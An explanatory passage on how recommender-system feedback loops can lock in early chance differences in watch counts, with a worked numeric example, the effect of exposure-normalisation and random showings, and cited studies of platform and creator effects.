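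A user's watch history affects what the platform shows next, whereas a deer's GPS record has no effect on where meadow grows. A mistaken inference about the user's preferences can therefore create data that seem to confirm it.

Raw watch counts can continue to favour one video over another that users like equally. For example, a platform might show two videos 100 times each on the first day, with users having a 20 percent chance of watching either video each time it is shown. By chance, they might watch the first 25 times and the second 15 times. If the platform divides the next day's 200 showings in proportion to those counts, the first video gets 125 and the second gets 75. On average, users will then watch them 25 and 15 times again.

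Dividing by exposure helps here. Over the two days, users watched the first video on 22 percent of showings and the second on 17 percent, so the gap is about half what it was. But if the platform had stopped showing the second video after the first day, its rate would have stayed at 15 percent. Reserving 10 random showings a day for it would bring its expected rate to 19.5 percent after three months.

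Zhan and colleagues found a pattern consistent with such a loop on Kuaishou. Over 11 months, the app showed progressively longer videos. They attribute this shift to the app's goal of increasing watch time, but the shift alone doesn't prove that, because creators may have made more long videos or users may have come to like them more.

The feedback loop can also change which items are available to show. Creators learn what the algorithm rewards and make more of it, and users follow accounts they found through the algorithm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that both effects could have influenced even their comparison timeline of recent tweets. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models the feedback between users' behaviour and popularity-based ranking, and examines how it affects misinformation and polarisation. Showing items at random can correct a platform's estimates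 of how much users like existing items, but it can't reveal how much users would have liked the items that creators stopped making.
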